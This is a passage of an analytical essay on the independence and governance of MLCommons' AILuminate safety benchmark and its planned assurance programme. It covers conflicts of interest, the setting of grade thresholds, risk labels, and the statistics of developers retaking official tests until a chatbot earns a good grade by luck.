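Their essay makes a general argument, based mostly on how companies and governments talk about evaluation. It doesn't discuss MLCommons or show that any consortium's benchmark favours its members. Part of the criticism fits MLCommons poorly, since MLPerf has detailed rules, published code and a formal procedure for objections. The concern about narrow interests fits better, because companies that submit MLPerf results also vote on objections, and employees of companies that make chatbots helped write AILuminate.

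Abdu and Jacobs also don't think that more formal procedures would solve the problem. A formal procedure can give extra authority to a choice that remains political, such as whose safety a test should measure. For example, AILuminate version 1.1 leaves out bias because MLCommons considers it a hazard that requires longer or repeated conversations to test. That is a plausible technical reason, but the civil rights organisations that asked NIST for discrimination tests would probably have prioritised bias and designed the test around it.

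MLCommons points to its directors' legal duty, its outside suppliers of prompts, and a working group open to academics and civil society. It admits that any test may favour one system over another, and says it intends to analyse the results to make testing as fair as possible.

These safeguards make it harder for one company to rig the test, but they don't deal with interests all the companies share. Every chatbot maker might prefer a lenient threshold for a good grade, and none would then have a reason to object. The directors' duty to MLCommons doesn't determine where the threshold should be. An open working group also favours organisations that can pay employees to attend its meetings. MLCommons could reduce the problem by letting people with no stake in the tested products set the thresholds, and by publishing their reasons.

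### The AILuminate Global Assurance Program

A programme that MLCommons announced in 2026, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, raises the same question of independence. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems that the programme could test, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, advises companies on managing risk. MLCommons wants the programme to supply the metrics missing from ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage AI.

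The programme has three parts:

- **A benchmarking service.** Developers will be able to use private benchmarks before they release a model, with practice tests for tuning it and official tests for verified results.
- **A risk label.** MLCommons plans to condense the results into a label that managers and other non-specialists can use when they choose a product.
- **A global framework.** MLCommons will provide technology for adapting the benchmarks to other languages, regions and industries.

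The label could give MLCommons more control over advertising than it has now. A company that displayed the label without permission would falsely suggest that MLCommons had assessed its product, which is the kind of confusion trademark law forbids. If large customers began to require the label, companies would also find it harder to avoid the test by choosing another benchmark.

The benchmarking service might itself let developers retake a test until they get a good grade by luck, because the announcement doesn't specify how many official tests a developer may take or whether MLCommons will publish every result. In the earlier example, a chatbot needs fewer than 120 bad answers out of 12,000 to be graded "very good". A chatbot that gives 126 on average has about a 28% chance of getting that grade by luck. With five attempts, each using fresh prompts, its chance of getting the grade at least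 once would be 81%. MLCommons could prevent this by publishing every official grade or by putting the number of attempts on the label.
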